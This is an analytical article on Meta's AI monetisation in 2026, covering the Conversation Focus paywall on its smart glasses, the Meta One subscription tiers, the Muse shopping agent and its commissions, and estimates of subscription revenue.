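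It does not explain why Meta chose to charge for Conversation Focus. In *Get Ready To Shell Out $20 Every Month*, Fadilpasic (2026) found it confusing that live translation stayed free and unlimited, although it needs an internet connection for some languages. Meta was planning to charge for a feature that costs it almost nothing per hour while giving away one that probably costs more. Meta may have expected people to pay more for better hearing than for translation.

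### Charging people who had already bought the glasses

Lovejoy also complained that Meta had "retroactively applied a paywall to a hardware product it already sold". Some owners called the change a "bait-and-switch", according to Fadilpasic.

*I already paid $300 for Meta's smart glasses*, in Tom's Guide, compares the limit with BMW's attempt to charge drivers a monthly fee for heated seats. Subscription Insider, a trade publication, says BMW dropped those subscriptions after finding that customers would not accept paying to use equipment already in their cars. Its writer thinks glasses owners were asking the same question: "What continuing value am I paying for?"

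The comparison is imperfect. A heated seat is complete when the car leaves the factory, but Meta released Conversation Focus as an update, and people who bought their glasses before September 2025 could not have been counting on it. EssilorLuxottica sold seven million pairs in 2025, according to Fadilpasic, but probably only a small share of those owners ever had the feature. Meta offered it only in Early Access, which it described on its sign-up page in May as open to "a limited number of customers". People who join a test of unfinished software also have less reason to expect it to stay the same.

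The objection is much stronger for people who bought glasses after Meta announced the feature without mentioning a fee. Meta could have avoided most of this complaint by applying the limit only to new buyers.

### People who are hard of hearing

The Tom's Guide article is by an editor with "small hearing problems" who used Conversation Focus in busy places and in quieter conversations with his wife. At AWE 2026, an augmented-reality trade show, he had met many people who used it because they were hard of hearing. Lovejoy called it an accessibility feature and thought some people might have bought the glasses for it. TechRadar's *Meta just paywalled a super-useful Ray-Ban smart glasses accessibility feature* uses the same description in its title.

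Meta told 9to5Mac that it does not consider Conversation Focus an accessibility feature because it is intended for people with normal hearing. Lovejoy dismissed this as semantics, since some people have more trouble than others following a conversation in a noisy room. None of these articles quotes a disability or hearing organisation, so the evidence about who relied on the feature comes from individual users and reviewers.

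Meta was consistent, since it states in its instructions that Conversation Focus "does not diagnose, treat, or compensate for hearing loss". But people can still use the feature to compensate for hearing loss, so it matters how well it works for them.

Steve Taddei, an audiologist, tested this for HearingTracker, a website that reviews hearing aids. He used a dummy head at HearAdvisor, a laboratory he co-founded, to measure how much the glasses would help someone with a common form of age-related hearing loss. He compared them with Nuance Audio, a pair of glasses that EssilorLuxottica sells as a hearing aid:

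| Test (score out of 5) | Nuance Audio | Ray-Ban Meta with Conversation Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Speech in noise | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Speech in quiet | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Avoiding feedback | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Sound of the wearer's own voice | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Music streaming | Not available | 4.3 |
| Overall | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The Ray-Ban Meta did worst at speech in noise, which Conversation Focus is meant to help with, though Nuance Audio did not score well on it either. Meta's overall score includes a high mark for music, which makes the two products look closer than they are for hearing help. Taddei concluded that the Meta glasses suit people "on the very low end of needing hearing help". Another HearingTracker article similarly says that people with mild or moderate hearing loss would benefit from more power and customisation.

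Those people had other options. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised Apple's Hearing Aid Feature for compatible AirPods Pro earphones. The FDA called it the first over-the-counter hearing aid software. Nuance Audio also has FDA clearance and European approval as a medical device, according to Engadget's *The FDA and EU clear Nuance Audio*. Buyers do not need a prescription for it, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

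| Product | Status in the US | Intended users | Price | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation Focus | Not a medical device | People with normal hearing in noisy places | Free with compatible glasses; $19.99 a month for extra time under the suspended plan | 3 hours a month free or 15 paid, under the suspended plan |
| Apple's Hearing Aid Feature | Over-the-counter hearing aid software | Adults with mild to moderate hearing loss | Included with AirPods Pro; the AirPods Pro 3 launched at $249 | No monthly limit; about 4 to 6 hours per charge |
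| Nuance Audio | Over-the-counter hearing aid | Adults with mild to moderate hearing loss | $1,100 at its US launch | No monthly limit |

The hearing aids are also more flexible. Conversation Focus amplifies only the voice directly in front of the wearer, according to UploadVR, while Nuance Audio and AirPods Pro can also amplify sounds from all around.

A year of Meta One Premium would have cost nearly as much as AirPods Pro, which have an authorised hearing aid built in. Someone with hearing loss who was choosing a product in July had a better option than the glasses, so it is hard to argue that Meta was withholding essential medical help. That option did little for people who already owned the glasses or who disliked wearing earphones all day.

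The limit would still have mainly affected people who have trouble hearing, because those who find conversation hardest are likely to use a hearing feature most. Meta said it was charging "power users", which makes sense for image generation, where the heaviest users may be professionals or enthusiasts. Meta did not address this difference when it argued that the feature was meant for people with normal hearing.

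### Fears of more charges

Sood warned that the limit would set a precedent for Meta to put more on-device features behind a paywall. The Tom's Guide editor wondered whether Meta would next put advertisements in the assistant's answers or charge a subscription for lenses that darken in the sun.

Meta first replied that the basic features would stay free. In a statement reproduced by Stuff, a spokesperson listed these as the voice assistant, live translation and "look and ask", which answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. He said the subscription "simply unlocks more access and more powerful features". By late July Meta was saying that "some premium features will be subscription-based over time".

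The critics were therefore right to expect more charges, but a charge for a new feature is different from a limit on an existing one. If Meta announces the price when it launches a feature, people can consider it before they buy the glasses. Owners could not consider the limit on Conversation Focus before they bought theirs.

### A limit even for subscribers

Mehrotra (2026) objected in *Meta will now charge you for the best AI feature* that paying would not remove the limit. Taddei thought that three hours a month might be enough for casual use, but that the limits could be a serious drawback for someone who wanted regular help at dinners, in meetings and while travelling. Someone who used the feature for four hours a week would need about 17 hours in an average month, two more than Meta would sell.

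Meta's claim that most people would not reach the limit reasonably answers the complaint that many owners would have to pay, but it does not explain why Meta would cut off those who had paid. A cap on AI images and videos protects the company from subscribers who cost more than they pay. But a subscriber who used Conversation Focus for 40 hours would cost Meta hardly any more than one who used it for 15.

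Meta had its weakest answer to the objection about the upper limit, since it gave no public reason for having one. It may have wanted to leave room for a more expensive plan, or copied the structure of its AI allowances without much thought.

### Meta suspends the limit

News that Meta had backed down came out on 24 and 25 July. In a statement to The Verge, which Techdirt reproduces, the company said of Conversation Focus, "We heard the feedback so we're pausing its subscription test for now." The feature would stay free for people in Early Access while Meta worked on "a better approach". Chen quotes a spokesperson as saying Meta was "still exploring all our options for the best approach".

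Meta did not concede that charging had been wrong when it suspended the limit. Yee defended subscriptions at the same time, and the company left open the possibility of limiting the feature later. Bode wrote in August that customers could expect more attempts to charge them for glasses that already cost between $300 and $800.

The limit was unlikely to bring Meta much money, and by then it was already making the glasses harder to recommend. Before the announcement, HearingTracker had given the Ray-Ban Meta 4.4 out of 5 for value. In July it added warnings to the review that the score reflected what was available at the time of testing. A $379 pair of glasses costs as much as 19 months of Premium, so a small number of lost sales would have cancelled out the subscription income.

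### A hearing aid that Meta will charge for

Two months later, Meta announced another hearing feature for its glasses, this one a medical device. TechRadar's *‘Glasses is the ideal form factor’* reported on 23 September that it would let the glasses serve as a hearing aid for people with mild to moderate hearing loss, with a US launch planned for later in 2026. *Meta brings FDA-cleared hearing enhancement to its smart glasses* (MacDonald, 2026) reported that owners would have to pay $150 or have a Meta One subscription after a 30-day free trial.

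The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database shows that the agency received Meta's application for software called Hearing assist on 17 December 2025, the month in which Meta said it was starting to release Conversation Focus. The FDA cleared the software on 13 July 2026, during the dispute over the limit. Meta had therefore been preparing a separate product for people with hearing loss since at least December 2025, which may help explain why it insisted that Conversation Focus was not such a product.

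According to the FDA (2026) clearance document, adults set up Hearing assist by testing their hearing through an iPhone app while wearing the glasses, which play a series of tones. The glasses then calculate and store a hearing profile that sets how much to amplify sounds for each ear. The wearer can adjust the volume, sharpness and balance, and choose whether to hear sounds from all around or mainly from the front. Meta designed the feature to run for at least three hours on a full charge. Three hours was also the free monthly allowance Meta had proposed for Conversation Focus.

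The glasses process the sound themselves, so Meta is again planning to charge for something that runs on hardware people have bought. But it has addressed two of the complaints from July. It announced the price before releasing the feature, and owners who don't want a subscription can pay $150 once, the price of seven and a half months of Premium. Meta also has clearer costs to recover this time, because a medical device needs clinical testing and must meet continuing regulatory requirements.

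The accessibility objection applies more directly to Hearing assist than it did to Conversation Focus, because Meta makes Hearing assist specifically for people with hearing loss. Apple includes an equivalent feature in the price of its earphones.

### The position in December 2026

The limit on Conversation Focus appears to have remained suspended into December 2026. Meta warned in its late July instructions that the feature "may require a paid subscription in the future". In late August, Meta's help page on AI allowances still covered only images, videos and Thinking mode.

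Meta's online description of Premium on 24 November listed no benefits for glasses. This is good evidence that Meta was not then selling extra hours of Conversation Focus with the plan, because a company has little reason to leave a benefit out of its sales material. It is much weaker evidence that Meta has given up the idea. Meta warns on the page that benefits vary by location and product and may change. The page also omits Hearing assist, which Meta had said in September would be available with a Meta One subscription, so the list is not a reliable guide to what Meta plans to charge for on its glasses.

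## September 2026: the worldwide launch of Meta One

Meta kept changing its plans while testing them over the summer. It renamed one and added benefits for creators and businesses, then began selling the whole range on 15 September.

### Meta One Plus becomes Core

On 26 August, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds new AI subscription packages*, reported two new tiers, Core and Premium, based on screenshots posted by the app researcher Radu Oncescu. Core was a new name for Meta One Plus, a matching plan that Meta had announced in May, but Hutchinson took it to be a new middle option for people who did not want to pay for Premium. EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* gives Core's price as $7.99 and lists what it includes, such as the three App Plus plans and a higher limit on AI images and videos.

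Meta gradually changed the plan's name from "Meta One Plus" to "Core". Some users could see "Core" in the app by 26 August, but Meta still used "Meta One Plus" in its instructions on AI usage that day. By the launch three weeks later, the plan was called Core everywhere. Meta gave no reason, but the change removed one of the four uses of "Plus" that M.G. Siegler had complained about. It also created a smaller ambiguity, because Meta promised at the launch that the "core" experience of its apps and Meta AI would stay free.

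Creators and businesses in the test got more benefits in August. Social Media Today described screenshots from another researcher, Jonah Manzano, that showed a bigger follow button on Reels (Meta's short videos), more use of AI replies in Messenger, and automatic invitations to follow for people who interact with a subscriber's posts. According to the article, there is little data on whether such invitations work.

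### The plans on sale from 15 September

Meta One offers more than 50 features in total, according to Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026). *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (Bell, 2026) lists prices from $2.99 a month for WhatsApp Plus alone to $499 a month for Max, a new plan for businesses and creators.

| Plan | Monthly price | Intended buyer | AI benefits | Main other benefits |
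|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Plus plans | WhatsApp $2.99; Instagram and Facebook $3.99 each | People who want extras in one app | None | Custom icons, Story features, extra pinned chats |
| Core | $7.99 | People who use several Meta apps | "More" images and videos | All three App Plus plans |
| Premium | $19.99 | Heavy users of AI | "Expanded" images and videos | Same as Core |
| Essential | $14.99 | Creators and small businesses | "More" images and videos, or automated replies to customers | Verified badge, impersonation protection, App Plus plans, 3 terabytes of storage |
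| Advanced | $49.99 (May test price) | Creators and businesses seeking a larger audience | "Even more" of the same | Easier to find in search, audience statistics, one chat a month with support staff, 6 terabytes |
| Expert | Between Advanced and Max | Creators and businesses with a small team | "Expanded" | Account access for 8 other people, five support chats a month, 15 terabytes |
| Max | $499 | Businesses with large teams or many accounts | "Maximum" | Account access for 30 other people, unlimited support chats, 30 terabytes |

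The benefits come mostly from the overview of the plans on Meta's website on 25 November, which lists no prices. *‘Meta One’ Subscriptions Launched for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (Qureshi, 2026) gives the launch prices of the personal plans, and *Meta launches Meta One for Business add-on packages* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives those of the cheapest and most expensive business plans. MediaPost reported the $49.99 price for Advanced in May. If Meta kept that price, Expert costs between $49.99 and $499.

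Meta did not raise the price of any personal plan between the May announcement and the launch. The main change was the addition of Expert and Max at the top of the range. A year of Max costs $5,988, about 62 times as much as a year of Core.

### What businesses get for up to $499

Max costs ten times as much as Advanced did in the May test, but most of its benefits with numerical limits increase by less. It offers five times the storage and allows clickable links in 12 Instagram posts a month instead of four. Only the credits for sending bulk messages on WhatsApp Business increase tenfold, from 500 to 5,000. Storage costs about $5 per terabyte with Essential, $8.33 with Advanced and $16.63 with Max. To justify the price of Max, a business would have to want its other benefits, such as unlimited support or access for a large team.

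Meta was previously reluctant to staff phone lines, but Expert and Max subscribers can now ask a member of staff to call them back about a problem on Facebook or Instagram. Max also includes a call with an adviser about content strategy every six months. Meta lists no human support for Essential, although in 2023 Meta Verified included better access to support staff for the same price when bought in the phone apps.

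Meta limits links so that it can charge businesses for something that can bring them customers. These limits don't ration computing power, as the limits on AI do, because a clickable link needs almost none. Meta may also want to discourage links because they take people out of Instagram, where they see ads. Businesses have less reason to object than the glasses owners did, because they can compare the price with the sales the links bring in.

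### Premium in May, July and November

Premium has cost $19.99 throughout, but Meta's list of what it includes has become shorter:

| Benefit | May | July | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three App Plus plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More AI images and videos | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More use of Thinking mode | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| More Conversation Focus | Glasses features promised, without details | 15 hours a month, until Meta suspended the limit | Not listed |
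| Faster support for glasses | Glasses features promised, without details | Yes | Not listed |

Thinking mode had been an important part of the offer. In May, Jungco expected Premium to provide more capacity for "deeper reasoning" as well as for images and video. Meta still listed thinking mode as a metered feature on 26 August but had dropped it from the description of Premium by 24 November.

The sales pitch probably changed at about the same time as the name. Before the launch, EMARKETER mentioned only images and videos when it described Core and Premium. On launch day, Qureshi said Premium's benefits were video generation, image-editing tools such as Instagram's Restyle, and other creative features.

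It is unclear whether Meta still limits Thinking mode. Meta's November description lists image and video models after "such as", so the allowance may cover other features too. Meta may have stopped metering Thinking mode, perhaps because it had become cheaper to run or because too few people reached the limit. Or it may have kept the limit and decided that images and videos were easier to sell. Either way, Premium is not worth buying for extra reasoning, because Meta no longer promises any.

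The glasses benefits may return. Reuters reported at the launch that Meta One would expand "soon" to the glasses and to Edits, Meta's video-editing app. By 25 November the four business and creator plans included cloud storage for Edits projects, but none of the six Meta One plans listed a benefit for glasses.

### The missing numbers

Meta publishes exact numbers for storage, links, support chats and shared access, but it describes AI use only in words. Core offers "more" AI use and Premium offers "expanded" use. The professional plans offer, in order, "more", "even more", "expanded" and "maximum" use.

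If Meta uses these words consistently, Essential has the same allowance as Core, Expert has the same as Premium, and Advanced, with "even more", is between the two. A creator paying $49.99 for Advanced would then be able to make fewer images than someone paying $19.99 for Premium. Meta may not intend the words to match across the two groups of plans, but a creator choosing between Advanced and Premium has no other information for comparing them.

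TechRadar's *Meta wants you to pay for more AI* describes Premium as providing "even more tokens", but Meta does not state the allowance in tokens or any other unit.

Nobody can work out what an image costs without knowing how many images the allowance covers, because the cost is the monthly price divided by that number. For example, an image would cost 2 cents if Core covered 400 images and 8 cents if it covered 100 (both allowances are invented). A rival charging 4 cents an image would be twice as expensive as Meta in the first case and half the price in the second.

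How much of the allowance each video uses is also unknown. Suppose again that Core covers 400 images, and that a subscriber makes 10 videos. The subscriber can still make 200 images if each video counts as 20 images, but none if each counts as 40. So even if Meta published the total allowance, subscribers could not work out what it covers without the rate for each kind of request.

The bundled App Plus plans make the comparison even harder, because they are worth more to some subscribers than to others. Comparing prices per image is also fair only if the images are equally good, and images from two companies that use different models may differ in quality.

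A subscriber could measure the allowance by paying for a month and counting how much use it permits. The result might not apply to other accounts, because Meta warns that benefits vary with location, linked accounts and apps, and may change. Meta says it shows people the available benefits before they subscribe. Unless it also tells them the size of the allowance then, they have to subscribe to find out.

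People who regularly reached Google's free limit could at least estimate the value of AI Pro's fourfold allowance, whereas people who reach Meta's free limit know only that paying would give them more.

### Where the plans are available and who can buy them

Meta had intended to begin testing the AI plans in three countries, and Qureshi reported in September that the plans were rolling out in all supported markets. Under the eligibility rules, a subscriber must be in a country where the plan is available, but Meta's help pages do not list those countries. The practical way to check availability is to look for Meta One in the app.

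On 25 November, Meta's overview of the service still opened with a notice that it was "currently in limited testing and isn't available everywhere yet", and the page about Core opened with the same notice on 4 December. Further down the overview, Meta wrote that Meta One was "becoming available globally". The notice is probably left over from the summer, since a company does not usually announce a worldwide launch for a limited test. But both statements would be true if Meta was still adding countries and accounts in stages, in which case "worldwide" in September did not mean that everyone could subscribe.

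Meta was also inconsistent about whether people could subscribe on a computer. According to the overview, Meta One was available through its iPhone and Android apps, and Meta was still "working to enable" sign-up on the web. The page about Premium, from a day earlier, already listed the web as a way to subscribe.

Apple's App Store or Google Play collects the payment, depending on the phone. The plan renews automatically on the same date in each billing period. Subscribers can change their payment details or cancel only through the store they originally used, so someone who moves from an iPhone to an Android phone would still have to manage the old subscription through Apple.

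There are restrictions on who can buy each plan:

- Meta requires Core subscribers to be at least 18, or the age of majority where they live.
- Facebook Pages and Instagram business accounts cannot buy Core or Premium. A shop that only wants to make more images has to pay at least $14.99 for Essential, which comes with a badge and storage it may not need.
- Governments, political organisations and politicians are not supposed to use the paid benefits, and Meta may cancel their subscriptions if they do.

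Core's benefits on 4 December were still the ones Meta had launched it with.

### The replies to Adam Mosseri

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promoted Meta One in a post that week and got a hostile response. In *Social media users hit back at Instagram's Adam Mosseri*, published in The National on 17 September, Combs (2026) called the reaction "damning". The same day, TechRadar published an article featuring a Threads post by the horror writer Joe Hill. The headline quotes a request for a deal "where you pay ME and I get no AI at all".

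Replies like this are weak evidence about how many people will subscribe. Replying is easy, and people who are annoyed have more reason to do it than people who are mildly interested in making more images. Meta also does not need most people to like the idea. Its apps averaged 3.60 billion daily users earlier in the year, so if 1% of them subscribed, Meta would have 36 million customers. It had already counted 15 million subscriptions and trials by the launch.

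The joke about paying for no AI points to a group of people who may want something Meta doesn't sell. None of the six plans removes AI features or advertisements from the apps. A few replies are not enough to show how large that group is or whether its members would really pay.

Meta also has much less reason to give in to these critics than it had to give in to the glasses owners in July, because people who dislike Meta One can choose not to buy it.

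A survey is a better guide than the replies because it also reaches people without strong opinions. EMARKETER found that nine in ten American internet users had heard of Meta AI but only 28.3% had tried it. That is fewer than a third of those who knew about it, even though Meta had put the assistant in apps that many of them used. Some people may have used it in a search box without realising, so the true share may be higher.

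People who have never tried the free assistant are unlikely to pay for more of it, which is a bigger problem for Premium than for Core.

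## Autumn 2026: Muse and the other ways Meta earns from AI

Subscriptions are one of the ways Meta makes money from AI, but advertising brings in far more. In autumn 2026 Meta launched an agent called Muse, which it intends to fund partly through commissions from shops, and began building a business to sell its models to other companies.

### How better predictions increase ad revenue

Meta sells ad space by auction. Advertisers usually bid for a result, such as a sale, and Meta's software multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that showing the ad to a particular person will lead to that result. Ad quality also counts, but broadly the ad with the highest expected value wins. More accurate predictions therefore let Meta earn more from the same space.

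Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for a sale and a restaurant-booking service bids $5 for a booking. Meta has one space to fill for each of two people, a keen runner and someone who often eats out. (The figures are invented, and each advertiser pays its full bid when it gets a result.)

| | Shoe ad: chance and expected value | Restaurant ad: chance and expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | 0.35%, 7 cents | 0.2%, 1 cent |
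| Diner | 0.05%, 1 cent | 1%, 5 cents |
| Average of the two | 0.2%, 4 cents | 0.6%, 3 cents |

Software with only the averages shows both people the shoe ad, which earns Meta 8 cents in total. Meta earns 12 cents if the software can distinguish between the two people and shows the diner the restaurant ad instead.

Meta's engineers write in *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) that ad recommendation systems must retrieve and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds. A system called Andromeda makes the first selection. The largest model, GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), learns from people's past behaviour across Meta's apps, and Meta uses it to train the smaller models that choose the ads.

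Meta has published several figures for the resulting gains. It said that ranking improvements in the second quarter produced 8.3% more ad clicks on Facebook and 15.7% more conversions, which are purchases or other actions the advertiser wants (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). Two weeks earlier, Meta had credited GEM with an 18.9% improvement in conversions across its apps, but it did not give a baseline, a period or a test method for that number (Rijo, 2026, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*). The second-quarter figures are more useful because they cover a stated period and a single app.

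Neither figure is a gain in Meta's revenue. An advertiser with a fixed budget of $1,000 may get 15.7% more sales and still pay Meta $1,000. Meta benefits if the advertiser then spends more, or if rivals bid more for the same ad space.

The average price per ad rose 14% in the third quarter, compared with 9% in 2025 as a whole. More effective ads could explain the faster growth, but Susan Li, the finance chief, also credited a stronger economy. Her remarks appear in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of Meta's earnings call on 21 October.

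AI also increases the number of ads Meta can show by choosing posts and videos that keep people watching. Li said changes to make Instagram's Reels recommendations more relevant had increased the time people spent watching Reels by more than 4% in the quarter. If Instagram shows ads at the same rate, it can show about 4% more of them in Reels, though some of the extra viewing may replace time spent in other parts of the app.

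Meta also gives advertisers AI tools for making ads. It earns from these tools when the ads perform better, or when a small business that could not afford a designer starts to advertise. In December 2026, advertising was by far the most developed of Meta's ways of earning from AI, because Meta already had the advertisers and any improvement applied to billions of users.

### Choosing ads from conversations with Meta AI

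Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. The policy took effect on 16 December 2025, but initially did not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including religion, health, politics and sexual orientation, to select ads.

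In Meta's example, someone who talks to the assistant about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The boot maker pays for the ad as usual, and the user pays nothing.

A conversation can be more informative than a click. Someone who watches a video about Portugal may just like the scenery, but someone who asks for a hotel in Lisbon for the first week of May is probably about to book one. The conversation adds less when Meta could have worked out the same thing from the person's other activity.

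Meta counts any resulting income as ordinary advertising revenue, so its accounts do not show how much the policy has added. But the company has had more conversations to use. Mark Zuckerberg said on the October call that the average time people spent with Meta AI had doubled since Meta began releasing its new models in April.

### Automated replies for businesses

Meta Business Agent answers customers' messages on a business's behalf, at any hour. A bakery could use it to tell people when the shop opens or whether it makes gluten-free cakes.

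Businesses can pay for more of these replies through Meta One, and the more expensive plans include more. In its November overview, Meta lists replies on WhatsApp Business for three of the four business plans and replies on Messenger for the Expert plan. It does not say how many replies are included, just as it does not give numbers for images and videos.

The agent can also make advertising more valuable. Many businesses buy ads that open a chat when someone taps on them. If nobody answers until the next morning, the customer may have gone elsewhere, wasting the money the business spent on the ad. A business that turns more of those chats into sales can afford to pay more for the ads.

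By December 2026 Meta was selling the agent as part of its Meta One plans. Meta does not report income from the agent separately. The plans also include badges, storage and support, so even subscriber numbers would not measure how much businesses value the automated replies.

### Muse, the personal agent

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, though the Associated Press later gave the month as August. Muse reached Canada on 18 September, according to *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026).

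People aged 18 and over can message Muse in its own app or on WhatsApp. Muse is an agent, so it can do more than suggest a flight, as a chatbot might. It can also find the airline's website, fill in the form and buy the ticket. It does this on a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's data centres, with its own web browser and storage for the user's data. Muse can also connect to the user's email and calendar, and suggest things to do without being asked.

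TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* explains that Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number, so the shop never sees the customer's real card details.

Meta lets most people use Muse for free. At the launch it announced two paid plans, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. These appear to be separate from Meta One, since Meta did not list any Muse benefits in its November overview of the Meta One plans. Someone who wanted both Power and Meta One Premium would therefore pay $39.99 a month.

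On the October call, Zuckerberg said that people who want the best models or a lot of computing would pay for subscriptions, as would businesses that use Muse for work. He also said Meta was building shopping tools and would charge merchants a commission on the sales Muse generates.

### What the early numbers show

Zuckerberg reported on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in about six weeks. About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. He said shopping was the most common use and that the average order was more than $200.

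These are strong figures for a new product, but they cover a short period in which many people were trying Muse for the first time. Zuckerberg said retention was more than twice that of Threads at the same stage. Retention is better evidence of lasting interest than the number of accounts, but six weeks is too short to show whether people will still use an agent a year later.

Large orders matter because a commission is only a small share of each sale. At a hypothetical 5% commission, Meta would earn $10 from a $200 order. A Power subscriber pays $240 a year, so a free user would have to place 24 such orders a year to match that. Zuckerberg said Meta already earned hundreds of dollars a year from each American user of its apps and expected to earn more than that from Muse users in the long run. Commissions alone could bring in that much only if people did much of their shopping and travel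 booking through Muse, or if Meta charged merchants a high rate.

Muse is also expensive to run. An agent may read many web pages and take dozens of steps to finish one task, so it needs far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Zuckerberg said he expected Muse to become more than ten times as efficient within a year and thought it could be highly profitable within a few years. In the meantime, he said, Meta would use cash from its main business to expand it.

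Muse was therefore popular by the end of October but still at an early stage as a business. Eastmoney's summary of the call suggests that Meta's AI businesses might start to add revenue in 2027.

### Muse compared with OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, do much the same work as Muse. OpenAI launched them in September for customers on its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, as Fortune reported that month.

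| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 8 September 2026, in the United States | September 2026, for subscribers to higher plans |
| What it can do | Browse the web, fill in forms, shop, use connected email and calendars | Browse the web, send email, shop through connected accounts |
| Cheapest access in December | Free | $20 a month |
| What $20 a month buys | More use than the free version | Entry to the service |

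The difference in price follows from how the two companies make money. OpenAI depends heavily on subscriptions, so it gains from giving people a reason to pay $20. Meta can use its advertising income to pay for free users while it tries to make Muse a habit. It also needs a very large number of users to earn much from commissions, and a $20 charge would keep most people out.

Free access could disadvantage users. If some merchants pay Meta a commission and others do not, Meta has a financial reason to have Muse recommend those that pay. There is no evidence that it does so, but customers choosing a shopping agent would want to know how Meta handles this conflict of interest.

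### Selling models to other companies

Meta is also starting to sell its AI models to businesses. Zuckerberg told investors in October that the company had set up an enterprise platform, led by CJ Desai. Its products include Muse Code, a programming tool, and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Meta's models for a fee. The models include Muse Wonder, the most capable one Meta had released, which came out that month.

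Zuckerberg argued that training a model is a large fixed cost, and that each sale that brings in more than the cost of running the model helps recover it. For example, if a model cost $1 billion to train (an invented figure) and Meta kept 50 cents of every dollar in sales after running costs, $2 billion in sales would cover the training.

Meta has less of an advantage here than in its other AI businesses. Its billions of app users do not make its API better for a bank or a software company, which can easily buy from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic instead. Meta has also released two models, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, that anyone can download and run without paying Meta for each request. Zuckerberg admitted the enterprise business's growth was hard to predict.

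### How charging for AI affects the rest of the business

Meta can earn money from a free assistant without subscriptions, because people's conversations with it help to sell ads. A tight limit on free use could reduce that ad revenue. Suppose 100 daily users reach a limit and one of them buys Core for $7.99 a month. At the 2025 average, the 100 users bring in about $460 a month in ad revenue. If the limit annoyed them enough to reduce that revenue by 2%, Meta would lose about $9 a month, more than it gained from the subscription, though it would also save some computing.

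Meta AI's limits mostly avoid this problem because they don't apply to ordinary chat. Meta probably learns more about what people want to buy from chat than from images. Someone who runs out of images can still ask the assistant about hotels and see ads on Instagram.

Muse is different because Meta has promised to keep conversations with it away from advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). Zuckerberg said in October that users could choose to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to make the content and ads there more personal. Both statements can be true if Meta uses information from Muse only when people opt in, but Meta would then learn less from Muse than from Meta AI. Meta was also preparing a version of the virtual machine whose contents even Meta could not read.

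A limit on Muse could still cost Meta commissions. Someone who uses up their free allowance researching a holiday may not have enough left for Muse to book it, and Meta earns its commission on the booking. Meta would do better to limit long tasks that are unlikely to lead to a purchase than to limit all tasks equally.

The same reasoning applies to the glasses. Zuckerberg said in October that Muse would come to them the following month and was central to how Meta expected to make money from them. He said Meta does not aim for large profits on the hardware and expects Muse to increase paid subscriptions substantially. That depends on people wearing the glasses often, and a three-hour limit on Conversation Focus would have given some owners less reason to wear them.

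## Subscription income compared with AI spending, to December 2026

Meta does not report its income from Meta One separately. The main evidence is a subscription count the company released in September and an outside estimate of its app-store sales that month.

### What the income figures measure

Reuters reported at the 15 September launch that Meta One had reached 15 million "subscriptions and trials". The total includes people on free trials, some of whom will have cancelled before paying, so it is not a count of paying customers. Someone with both Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus may also count twice, since Meta did not describe the figure as a number of people.

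If all 15 million were paying, their payments would total $538 million a year at the price of WhatsApp Plus, $1.4 billion at the price of Core and $3.6 billion at the price of Premium. The total would probably be near the bottom of that range, because Meta had sold the App Plus plans worldwide since May but was still testing the AI plans.

Meta does not seem to have given a newer count with its results on 21 October. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that he expected income from subscriptions, but the figures he gave were for users of the Muse agent, most of whom pay nothing.

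The outside estimate comes from a TechCrunch article, reposted by Ammon News, that credits the market-research firm Appfigures. In the week of 9 September, Instagram's worldwide revenue averaged $1.2 million a day and Facebook's reached $528,000. However, Apptopia, another firm that estimates app sales, probably published the original estimate. In Sizov (2026), *Meta розширює можливості підписки з орієнтацією на штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian translation that keeps TechCrunch's links, the name Appfigures links to a page on Apptopia's website. The page's address mentions record subscription revenue for Instagram and Facebook in September.

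Most of this money had little to do with AI. The week began six days before the worldwide launch of Meta One, and TechCrunch presented the figures as evidence that the App Plus plans were succeeding. Instagram's daily revenue had risen 475% from the week before and Facebook's 143%. Together the two apps had already been making about $426,000 a day, and the increase added about $1.3 million a day.

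The estimate could be too low. It covers only two apps, leaving out WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, and Dubach points out in *where mobile money goes now* that figures for in-app purchases miss subscriptions billed outside the app stores.

It could also overstate revenue in a normal week. A monthly subscriber who joins on 10 September pays that day and not again until 10 October. A week in which many people join therefore brings in more than a later week with the same number of subscribers. Instagram's revenue rose almost sixfold in a week, which suggests that many people had just subscribed or reached the end of free trials.

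TechCrunch also does not say whether the estimate is before or after app store commissions. Appfigures' *September Was a Mixed Month for Streamers* (2025) uses income after fees, but that does not settle the question if the estimate came from Apptopia.

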